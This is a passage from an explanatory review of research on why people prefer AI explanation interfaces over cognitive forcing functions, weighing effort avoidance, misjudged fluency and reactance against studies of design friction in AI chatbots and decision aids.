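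| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per right answer, hard mazes | Lower with the larger bonus (0.93) |

The numbers in brackets are coefficients from the researchers' statistical models, not percentage points. They appear to be on a log-odds scale. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times higher without the route. For example, the chance of accepting one could be 60% without the route and 21% with it. The coefficient for the larger bonus would correspond to a fall from 60% to about 37%.

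Written routes were no better than no explanation, even though they contained the same information as highlighted routes. This fits well with the view that users avoid mental effort. It also suggests that designers can't judge an explanation by how much information it contains.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. But people given the hard mazes may instead have tried to find the exit and failed. The researchers deliberately left out any medium or hard maze that all six of their testers could solve, so some participants may have accepted a wrong answer because they had no better one. The bonus experiment is the best evidence against this as a full explanation, because money can make people try harder but can't give them an ability they lack.

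The fifth experiment, with 76 people, is the most relevant to what users like. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing one with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much people would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one. Nineteen credits were worth about two cents.

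In these experiments, people were willing to pay for the kind of explanation that reduced overreliance more. This fits the effort view, which predicts that when a design makes checking easier, people will both like it and rely on the AI more correctly. A forcing function instead makes it harder to rely on the AI without thinking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe as a cost.

Few real tasks come with an explanation that is so easy to check. Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, but the three reasons on the loan officer's screen were all true. The nearest equivalent would be a list of the documents the system had used, which would show that the employer's letter was missing. That would make the check easier, but the officer would still have to read and understand the letter.

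### Comparing the view with the 2021 ratings

The clearest support for the effort view in the 2021 experiment comes from the group without AI, who found the task hardest and liked their condition least. The view easily explains why people like having help with hard work.

Avoidance of mental effort explains less well why users prefer explanation interfaces to forcing functions, because people found the task about equally difficult with both. Differences between people don't support the view either. Among those using AI, the half with low Need for Cognition found the task significantly harder than the other half (3.10 against 2.62). If effort largely determined liking, they should have liked the systems less, but they liked them slightly more (3.80 against 3.56, not a significant difference).

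A defender of the effort view could reply that the difficulty question measured the wrong thing. "I found this task difficult" refers to the meal puzzle, which was the same on every screen. The burden of an extra step might show up in the complexity ratings instead, and people did rate forcing functions as more complex. This objection is fair, but it also weakens other evidence for the effort view. Grund and colleagues make much the same complaint about the effort item in the meta-analysis. If difficulty ratings are a poor measure of thinking, they are also poor evidence that thinking is unpleasant.

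Another reply is that the forcing functions may not have required much extra thought, since people can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking about carbohydrates. If so, the effort view predicts similar difficulty and similar liking, which is what the whole sample showed. The 2021 experiment is then consistent with the effort view, but it isn't evidence that people dislike friction because of the effort.

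People who enjoy thinking liked forcing functions less than explanation interfaces. On average, they also rated the task slightly harder with forcing functions, while the other half of participants rated it slightly easier and liked forcing functions slightly more. Each half preferred the design with which the task felt easier, which gives some support to the view that users avoid mental effort. But neither difference in difficulty was significant, so the pattern could easily be chance.

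A better reply is that people who enjoy thinking may still dislike other kinds of effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with high Need for Cognition were more likely than others to choose methods that saved manual work, even when those methods took more thought. Such people might enjoy the meal puzzle and still resent an extra click or a pointless wait. This reply is plausible, but it gives up the claim that users avoid mental effort. If these users object to the waiting and clicking, they dislike the way the designs made them think, and a different design might not bother them.

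## The view that users mistake ease for quality

On this view, a loan officer prefers the explanation interface because they mistakenly believe they decide better with it. Reasons that are easy to follow can make the officer feel they have understood the application, and a system can seem competent simply because it gives reasons. Evidence could correct this mistake about their own performance. An officer who wants to save effort, by contrast, can prefer the interface even while knowing that it leads to more mistakes.

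Researchers have shown convincingly that people can feel they are doing better with a method that serves them worse. They have less evidence that ease causes this misjudgment, and little evidence that it does so when people use AI systems.

### Fluency

Psychologists call the felt ease of taking in information "fluency." It matters because people can't directly observe the quality of their own thinking. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* explains that they have to infer it from cues, and one of those cues is effort. If an answer took a long time to find, people trust it less.

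Treating ease as a sign of understanding is usually sensible, because people who know a subject well do find it easier. But ease can also come from the way someone presents the material. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with two versions of a five-minute video lecture. The lecturer spoke fluently in one version, but avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow in the other. Students expected to remember less from the second version, but they remembered just as much.

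The three reasons on the loan officer's screen are short, true and clearly written. The officer understands them at once and feels well informed about the application, but reasons can be easy to read without accounting for the letter on the last page. An officer who has to answer first feels less well informed, because the file is long and partly ambiguous, and so may enter a better answer with less confidence in it.

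### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people remember later. Examples are spreading study over several days, mixing topics together and testing oneself instead of rereading. His theory separates two properties of a memory, which *The Influence of Signaling on the Disfluency Effect in Multimedia Learning* summarises. Storage strength is how deeply a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. The theory explains the mistake as follows:

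1. A student rereads a chapter. Everything in it comes to mind easily, so retrieval strength is high.
2. Going over material that already comes easily adds little storage strength.
3. Another student closes the book and tries to recall the chapter. This is slow and some attempts fail, but the work of recalling adds more storage strength.
4. While studying, both students can feel only retrieval strength. Rereading therefore feels like learning, and self-testing feels like failing.
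5. Some weeks later, retrieval strength has faded for both, and the student who practised recalling remembers more.

The advantage of testing over rereading is well established, according to *Building theories of knowledge translation interventions*, a paper on feedback for health professionals. But *Contemporary pedagogy?* points out that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to deal with it.

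*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (2026) applies the theory to chatbots. When a student asks for a summary of a chapter, the AI does the work that would have fixed the chapter in the student's memory, and the polished result may leave the student overconfident. The paper argues this without testing it in an experiment. The theory also doesn't fully fit forcing functions, because Bjork was concerned with what people remember later, while a forcing function is meant to improve a decision now. Step 4, in which people judge a method by how easy it feels, carries over most directly.

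### Physics students who misjudged what they had learned

Deslauriers and colleagues tested this with 149 students in two physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students into two groups for two classes. In the class on static equilibrium, one group had a lecture while the other had active teaching. In the class on fluids, the groups swapped, so every student experienced both methods. The instructors also swapped methods, so a better instructor could not explain the results.

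In the lectures, the instructor explained the material and solved example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried the same problems in small groups with the instructor's help, then saw the same solutions. The slides and handouts were identical. At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a multiple-choice test. A colleague who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the test, so neither method had an advantage.

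Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active teaching than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures were normally distributed, the average student after an active class would score higher than about 68% of students after a lecture, but would rate their own learning lower than about 71% of those students rated theirs. Students also agreed more strongly after lectures than after active classes that they wished all their physics courses were taught the same way.

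This is much stronger evidence than the correlations in the 2021 AI experiment. Random assignment and the swap show that the method itself raised scores and lowered ratings, and rule out the explanation that trusting students gave high ratings and did badly on tests.

Whether fluency was the reason students felt they learned more from lectures is less clear. Of 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and all but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. In a statistical analysis, the researchers used agreement with "The instructor was effective at teaching" as a measure of fluency. Students who agreed with that statement felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once the analysis included fluency, the teaching method no longer made a significant difference to how much students felt they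 had learned.

However, this statement was also one of the four in the researchers' overall measure of how much students felt they had learned, and the answers to all four were closely related. A student who liked the class for any reason would probably agree with both statements. Further interviews suggested that students took the statement to be about clear explanations, organisation and flow. This supports the researchers' case but doesn't settle it, because students may judge a class to be clear and well organised partly because they liked it.

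The lecturers also tried to be as fluent as possible, so ordinary lectures may produce a smaller gap. Other studies of active teaching have had mixed results:

- In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little.
- In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions.
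- In *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning*, ratings for the two formats differed little or not at all.

The medical trial suggests that more experienced learners may judge their own learning better. If that is right, a loan officer with ten years' experience may be less easily misled than a first-year physics student. But the trial covered different content from the Harvard classes, which could also explain the difference.

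### Misreading effort and avoiding it

Students who prefer lectures might be avoiding work. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* (Macaluso, Beuford and Fraundorf, 2022) compared this explanation with the idea that people misread effort as a sign of poor learning.

Participants learned to recognise bird families from pictures. In one schedule they saw all the pictures of one family before moving on to the next ("blocked"), and in the other the families were mixed together ("interleaved"). After each schedule they rated how much effort it took, how much they had learned and how familiar the method was. Then they chose a schedule for future learning. Earlier research had found that interleaving generally works better for material like this, and a test in the second experiment confirmed this.

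The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through a third thing and a part that doesn't. In a simple linear version,

total effect of effort on choice = (a × b) + c′,

where a is how much each extra point of effort changes the feeling of learning, b is how much each point of that feeling changes the chance of choosing the schedule, and c′ is the effect of effort that remains. If people misread effort, a × b should be negative. If they simply dislike it, c′ should be.

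Suppose each extra point of effort lowers the feeling of learning by 0.5 points, and each point of that feeling raises the chance of choosing the schedule by 20 percentage points. Misreading effort as poor learning then lowers the chance by 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points. If the chance falls by 12 percentage points in total, dislike of effort accounts for the other 2.

In both of their experiments, Macaluso and colleagues found that people who felt interleaving took more effort also felt they learned less from it, and were less likely to choose it. The earlier research that introduced this method found the same pattern in all three of its studies. It found a separate dislike of effort in only two of them, and only when people rated both schedules afterwards. Similarly, people felt they learned less from an unfamiliar schedule and avoided it for that reason. People could avoid forcing functions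 for the same reason, since most have never used software that withholds its answer.

These results favour the view that people misread effort as a sign of poor learning over the view that they simply avoid effort. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less effort, so someone who was really struggling to tell the birds apart would report both more effort and less learning without misreading anything. Participants were also choosing how best to learn, whereas a loan officer with a pile of files to finish by the end of the day has other reasons to choose the easier screen, such as saving time.

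### Two kinds of AI explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, looked for the same kind of mistake with AI advice. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave a recommendation with one of two explanations. One showed four pictures of meals the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

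The researchers kept the results of 102 people. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, which were pictures for half the questions and lists for the other half. The table covers these 65.

| Measure | Similar pictures | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted more | 35% | 65% |
| Found more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
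| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the lists, but participants caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. On questions with two possible answers, they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations with the lists and 37% with the pictures. The researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Everyone in this comparison used both the lists and the pictures, so differences between people can't account for the result as easily as they can for the 2021 correlations.

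The preference lowered people's overall accuracy very little, because they did slightly better with the lists when the AI was right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, these figures work out to about 74 right answers in 100 with pictures and 73 with lists. A user who judged the two designs by overall results would have had little reason to prefer either. If users were mistaken, it was about how well they would notice the AI's errors.

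The experiment also supports the idea that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.56 among people who saw explanations and 3.17 among those who saw only recommendations. But people who saw explanations were also right more often (74% against 68%), so they may have been right to trust the AI a little more. Stronger evidence comes from a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people trusted a biased system almost ten times more when its explanations hid the bias than when they revealed it.

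Ease may not explain the preference for lists. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to study the explanations to predict what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. These participants rated the lists as more mentally demanding than the pictures, and 62% preferred the pictures. Yet most people doing the real task preferred the lists, which the proxy-task participants had found harder to work with.

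The researchers suggest that people in the real task avoided the effort of studying the lists and just accepted the recommendation. They also suggest that the lists may have made the AI look more competent because the lists took more thought. This second suggestion is almost the reverse of the fluency account, because it means people took difficulty as a sign of quality. The lists also didn't make people in the real task feel they understood the AI better, though one would expect that effect if the lists had simply been easier to take in.

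A smaller study fits the fluency account better. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud. Ten found the pictures easier to understand and eight preferred them. Many said the pictures made mistakes easier to spot, yet the researchers observed, without a statistical test, that participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had pictures. These participants seem to have taken ease as a sign that they were checking well.

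Both designs in the 2020 experiments were explanation interfaces. The experiments show that people can prefer one explanation even though they catch fewer errors with it, but they did not test whether people make the same mistake about designs that make them think harder.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested designs that make users think harder in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

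After reading the plan and draft, people went through one of four procedures, depending on their group:

- The "assumptions" group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- The "what if" group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

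Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted it as overreliance if someone accepted a faulty plan or draft without noticing the mistake.

The detailed results are much less clear than the abstract's claim that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most, while users perceived the "what if" question as more helpful. That pattern would be a clear case of users misjudging which kind of question helps them.

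Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the "what if" question, a significant difference. The reported effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless overreliance was very common or very rare. However, neither question differed significantly from having no question. The test also appears to treat each person's three answers as if they came from three different people, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant.

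The paper's appendix reverses the order of the main results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives accuracy as 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with none and 58% with "what if". The paper doesn't settle why, but the most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong answers as right ones, because the order of which tasks people found harder is also reversed. If so, the true figures would be 67% with the assumptions question and 48% with none, and the case for that question would be stronger than the main results suggest. If not, the assumptions question made people worse at judging the AI's work.

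The ratings don't show the mismatch either. On the five-point helpfulness scale, ratings for the "what if" and assumptions questions did not differ significantly. People rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, even though they found the pair more mentally demanding than the assumptions question. If people mistook ease for quality, they should have rated the pair lower. They may instead have felt that more questions meant more help.

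In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions question, the "what if" question and the version with no question. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred "what if" and one preferred no question. This is too few people to prove much, but when they could compare the designs, the most popular was the question that had done best in the main experiment.

### Trust in the same AI

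One result from the 2021 experiment fits this view better than the effort view. Participants who enjoy thinking trusted the AI less when they used forcing functions, although its accuracy was the same in every design. A dislike of effort could explain why someone likes a demanding screen less, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would trust the AI less. Lower trust makes more sense if they took the awkward screen as a sign of a poor system. But these participants also caught more errors with forcing functions, so their lower trust may just reflect the mistakes they noticed.

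### Showing people their own results

The two views differ on what should happen when people learn how well they did with each design. If users prefer the explanation interface because they wrongly think they decide better with it, seeing their scores should change their minds. If they already know that it leads to more mistakes and prefer it to save effort, seeing their scores should not change their preference.

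The distinction isn't perfect, because someone who wants to save effort might accept friction after learning that it prevents more mistakes than they had thought. But that person had misjudged their own performance, so a change of preference would still show that self-assessment was part of the problem.

The two experiments by Buçinca and her colleagues and the one by Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this, because none of them showed people their own scores with each design and then asked again which they preferred. The closest evidence comes from the physics students. Deslauriers and colleagues showed each student the study's results at the end of the interview, and 14 of the 17 said that seeing them would affect how they studied. This is encouraging, but the students saw results for the whole group rather than their own, and intending to study differently is not the same as coming to like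 active classes.

The Harvard team believes that preferences change with experience. Harvard University quotes Deslauriers as saying that overall course evaluations rose in every course the university had converted to active learning. The evaluations don't establish whether this happened because students saw that they were learning more, because they got used to the method, or because the instructors improved. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that struggling is a sign of deep learning. A bank could also tell its loan officers why the screen makes them answer first, but being told that the method works is weaker evidence than seeing their own results.

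A direct test would have people use both kinds of design on cases with known answers. A random half would then see how many of the AI's mistakes they had caught with each design, and everyone would choose one for a further round of paid work. If people had misjudged their performance, those who saw their scores should choose the forcing function more often than those who didn't. The few who had done better with the explanation interface should choose that more often after seeing their scores, which would help show that people were responding to their results rather than to a hint from the researchers.

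The test would need far more error cases than the 2021 experiment had. If each person had the 2021 average chance of catching an error (8% with explanation interfaces and 27% with forcing functions) and saw three error cases with each design, only about 51% would catch more errors with the forcing function. About 39% would catch the same number with both, usually none, and 9% would catch more with the explanation interface. Nearly half would therefore see nothing in their own results to change their minds, even though the forcing function more than tripled their chance of catching an error.

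## The view that users object to how friction is designed

A 30-second wait gives a loan officer time to think about an application, but it also prevents the officer from moving on sooner, which may be the only part the officer minds. On this view, people are willing to think but dislike losing control over their work or doing work that seems pointless.

This view would explain why the people who enjoy thinking were the ones who rated forcing functions lower in the 2021 experiment. It would also mean that designers could make friction less annoying without reducing how much users think. The best evidence comes from studies of AI writing tools. People found some kinds of friction much more frustrating than others, and found writing without AI hardly frustrating. But the least frustrating friction also took the least effort, and few of the studies involve deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

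### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or feel they are about to lose it, become motivated to get it back, a state he called reactance. According to the summary of the theory in *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), the restricted option becomes more attractive, and people think less of whoever restricted it. The reaction is stronger when people lose more freedom, when they wanted the option more, and when the restriction seems aimed at them personally.

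In Brehm's example, Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes potters in his workshop. One Sunday, Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. Golf now appeals to him less, although he would probably have chosen it anyway. An officer who enjoys working through loan applications might likewise resent a screen that requires them to do it. This explanation fits the 2021 ratings well, but that experiment did not measure reactance.

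Fitzsimons and Lehmann tested the theory on advice. They gave 130 students descriptions of four granola bars, two of which were clearly better on taste and calories. The students then read a recommendation from either a health magazine or a stranger at a shopping mall. When the magazine recommended one of the good bars, 71% of students chose it, and they rated their satisfaction with the decision at 8.8 out of 10. When the magazine advised against the same bar, 93% chose it, but satisfaction was only 4.7. The stranger's advice made no significant difference.

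Two further experiments support reactance as the explanation:

- Of the students whom the magazine advised against the good bar, 95% chose it if they expected to receive the bar they picked. Only 44% did if they expected a random one. People resisted the advice only when they had a real choice to defend.
- Students also filled in a questionnaire about how much they resent restrictions. When the magazine advised against the bar, 79% of the more resentful half chose it, compared with 36% of the others.

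The groups were small (about 16 students each in the first experiment), so the exact percentages are unreliable. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an online experiment on advice with 955 people. Reactance theory's two-step process, in which people first sense a threat to their freedom and then react against it, fitted the results better than the alternatives the researchers considered.

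None of this research tested compulsory steps, and reactance isn't clearly a reason to prefer either kind of decision screen. An explanation interface gives officers advice they haven't asked for. The "update" design closely resembles the granola experiment, because the officer forms an opinion and then hears an expert disagree. An officer who has entered "refuse" may defend that answer even when the AI's "approve" is right. Reactance theory suggests people should resent the "on demand" design least, because it gives advice only when they ask for it. But in the 2021 experiment, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other two forcing functions.

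How a system treats its users can also affect whether they object to friction. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants said that politeness in a chatbot's feedback reduced their anger and their sense that it threatened their freedom. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared AI help that people requested by pressing a button with help that arrived on a timer. People with the timer had less direct control but did not report a loss of agency. The paper suggests this was because the timer followed their own settings. If so, people may accept a delay they have chosen more readily than one their employer has imposed.

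### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

Helen Chen and Katy Gero provide the most detailed comparison of different kinds of friction in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They asked 24 people to write eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each of six modified chatbots:

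- **Long prompts:** users had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was only about half as long as the prompt.
- **Draft first:** users wrote their own tentative answer before the chatbot commented on it and added to it.
- **Timer:** users saw the reply for 15 seconds at a time and had to move a slider to see it again.
- **Held keys:** users could read the reply only while holding down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys.
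- **One sentence:** the chatbot gave one sentence per turn.
- **Questions only:** the chatbot replied with questions that challenged the user's thinking.

The table shows how much each average rose compared with the ordinary chatbot. Mental demand, effort and frustration come from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which has 21 steps per item in its standard form. Ownership is how strongly people felt the writing was theirs, on a five-point scale. Recall is the share of their own text that people remembered later in the session, from 0 to 1.

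| Design | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 7.33 | 8.75 | 7.58 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Timer | 6.63 | 7.54 | 7.54 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Questions only | 8.00 | 9.21 | 6.54 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| One sentence | 5.54 | 6.88 | 5.83 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Held keys | 4.34 | 5.91 | 5.74 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Draft first | 3.42 | 3.96 | 2.29 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
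| No AI | 6.71 | 6.13 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

All six frictions increased overall workload. Frustration rose most with long prompts, almost as much with the timer, and least when people drafted an answer first.

In interviews, people mostly complained that the designs gave them too little for their effort or got in their way. One person objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another, using the timer, kept losing the text before finishing it. The chatbot that only asked questions annoyed someone who had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it, but someone who wanted to think critically found its questions helpful.

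The ratings also fit the view that people dislike effort. In a linear fit to the averages for the six frictions, frustration rises by about 0.88 points for each extra point of effort, close to the 0.85 that David and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. So people may have found drafting first the least frustrating simply because it was the least work.

Writing without AI doesn't fit that line. It took about as much effort as holding down the keys and was more mentally demanding, but it raised frustration by only 1.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the keys. The line predicts an increase of about 5.1 for its effort rating. This is the best evidence that people can think hard without getting frustrated. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with 24 people, because the 95% confidence interval for writing without AI (−0.4 to 3.8 points) is entirely below the one for the timer (5.0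 to 10.0).

Reactance may be part of the reason. People holding down keys saw the AI's reply disappear when they let go, while people writing alone had no reply to lose. A simpler explanation is that people had good reason to be annoyed. They expect a writing tool to help, but five of the six frictions created more overall workload than having no tool. Writing also took longer on average with all six, at about 5.2 to 6.6 minutes, compared with 4.5 minutes alone and 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot.

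This doesn't mean people would choose to work without AI. In the 2021 experiment, people without AI were the least willing to keep using their version, though their puzzle was harder and nobody asked them about frustration.

All six frictions made people feel more ownership of their writing, which users might value. But long prompts, which raised ownership more than most of the other frictions did, were also the most frustrating.

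Drafting first was the only friction that did not significantly improve recall, which weakens the case for it. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, the chatbot could still turn it into finished text for them to use. The design may have been pleasant partly because it left so much of the work to the chatbot.

They also show that people can be wrong about which work is pointless. One participant called the timer "a waste of time", but people remembered about 67% of what they wrote with it, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites similar findings from outside AI. People make fewer mistakes copying text when it takes more work to read, and can do better on spatial tasks when they have to brush virtual frost off the screen. If people resent a step because they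 wrongly think it does nothing, their objection comes from misjudging what helps them, as the previous view says.

### How people get around friction

Some of Chen and Gero's participants met the requirement for long prompts without putting more thought into them. One added strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. The researchers had tried to prevent padding by rejecting prompts that repeated a sentence more than three times, but participants found other ways to pad them.

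With the timer and the held keys, some people asked for shorter replies that they could read or remember before the text disappeared. Others stopped using the replies. "I just wrote it myself," one said. Doing so reduced their reliance on AI, but it doesn't mean they examined the AI's answers more carefully.

Both the effort view and the design view can explain why someone would pad a request with rows of letters. Typing the letters was pointless work, so the person was not avoiding all effort, only the effort of composing a longer request. They may have avoided it because thinking is unpleasant, as the effort view suggests, or because the short request was already good enough, as the design view suggests.

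The "update" design has the same weakness, since a loan officer can type in a careless first answer. A low rating from that officer would be weak evidence that people dislike thinking.

### Making the AI available once people have started

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a requirement that is harder to meet with padding. They had 398 people each write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Some worked without AI, and some had a standard chatbot that would write text on request.

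A third group used a design that Su and colleagues call "Engage-to-Unlock". At first, the chatbot offered guidance but did not write the essay for them. Text generation became available once their draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim. A language model checked the draft, and a ring on the screen showed progress. A full position and a full claim counted for 50% each, and a partial version of either counted for 25%.

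The fourth group had the same guided chatbot, but text generation became available regardless of their progress, after the time it had taken someone in the third group to unlock it. This "time-matched" group was meant to separate the effect of having to contribute from that of waiting.

Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages for errors, without AI help. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it did not support.

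| Average | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes checking | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Prompts sent | n/a | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from AI | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Disruption to writing (1 to 7) | n/a | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.12 |

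People using Engage-to-Unlock reported significantly more effort than those using the standard chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more frustration. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much control they felt over the writing, how satisfied they were with the essay or how disruptive they found the AI support, though the Engage-to-Unlock group rated their control slightly higher. Total time was almost identical because that group spent about five minutes longer writing and five minutes less checking.

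This is encouraging for the design view, because people worked harder without clearly becoming more frustrated. But the experiment could easily have missed an increase in frustration. If frustration rose with effort at the rate David and colleagues found, the extra 0.68 points of effort would add about 0.58 points of frustration. If frustration ratings also varied about as much as disruption ratings, an experiment of this size would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting that increase.

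Faster checking did not make people significantly more accurate overall. Average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. When people using Engage-to-Unlock spotted a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, significantly more often than people using the standard chatbot (78%). Across all flawed passages, they found and correctly identified 44% of the flaws, compared with 38% for the standard chatbot, but this difference was not significant.

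Su and colleagues suggest that people checked faster because they had already thought about the sources while writing. They may also have hurried because the essay had taken longer, though they were no less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether Engage-to-Unlock reduces overreliance, because the passages were not recommendations that people could accept or reject.

Engage-to-Unlock also differed from the standard chatbot by more than a delay. It offered guidance from the start, and people sent about 81% of their prompts to the guided chatbot. Of the 98 who unlocked text generation, 52 never used it. They may already have had the help they wanted, which would explain a lack of frustration.

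Comparing Engage-to-Unlock with the time-matched group tests the design view more directly. If people object to arbitrary limits, they should resent the time-matched limit, which ignores their progress, more than the Engage-to-Unlock limit, which they can remove by doing useful work. Effort, control, satisfaction and disruption did not differ significantly between the two groups, although people using Engage-to-Unlock sent more prompts and checked faster.

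Unfortunately, this comparison has several faults:

- The researchers recruited the time-matched group later and separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They had assigned people to the other three groups at random.
- A software error stopped the timer at 20 minutes, so 14 of the 94 people in the time-matched group never received text generation as scheduled.
- Another 20 did not receive it either, because they submitted their essays too early or because the person they were matched with had never unlocked it.
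- The ring on the screen copied the matched person's progress. Some people may not have noticed that it had nothing to do with their own draft, in which case the limit would not have seemed arbitrary.

The first two faults also make it uncertain whether linking text generation to people's own work was what made them check faster.

### Designers who liked friction and designers who didn't

The same friction can annoy one person and please another. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for coming up with product ideas. The tool showed its ideas normally at first, then with every second word hidden, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors.

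Three of the designers mostly made use of the difficulty. One treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", and another thought of ideas while waiting for the words to appear. A fourth designer already skimmed AI text for keywords, so the missing words hardly mattered. The other two resisted. One rejected all three kinds of friction: "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying." The other adapted to the missing words and the delay at first, but gave up when the metaphors were introduced.

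Kocaballi and colleagues propose that people differ in "friction disposition", meaning how readily they see an obstacle as an invitation to contribute. In interviews before the tasks, the two participants who later resisted friction had seemed less comfortable with ambiguity and keener for AI to save them work. This is weak evidence for a general trait, because the study had only six participants and the researchers judged their attitudes from remarks about AI that nearly revealed whether they would like friction. The metaphors always came last, so tiredness may also explain why one designer gave up on them.

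The researchers connect the resistance to reactance, suggesting that people were defending their freedom to work efficiently. But if getting work done quickly counts as a freedom, reactance can explain any dislike of extra effort, and the two views make the same predictions. The designer who called friction annoying seems to have been saving effort more than defending a choice. This designer wanted the AI to supply ideas "so I can move on", and had copied its ideas word for word when there was no friction.

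The study's findings also seem to conflict with those of the 2021 experiment. Designers who said they wanted to do their own thinking generally welcomed friction, whereas people who enjoy thinking gave the 2021 forcing functions lower ratings. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Broken text and metaphors gave the designers material for their own ideas, but the meal puzzle had one correct answer, and the forcing functions mostly controlled when people saw the AI's suggestion. The conflict may also be due to chance, since the study had six designers and the 2021 result was modest.

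### Decisions rather than writing

The writing studies can't show how frustrating the same steps would be in a bank. A writer can use part of an AI's reply, change it or take it in a new direction, but a loan officer usually has to approve or refuse a loan, which leaves fewer ways for friction to feel creative. The officer may also handle dozens of similar files a day, so a step that is interesting once could become tedious.

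One recent study supports the effort view instead. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI would advise only selectively, and it withheld advice on a random selection of their decisions. Among these participants, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received than similar people whose AI always advised. Those who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less.

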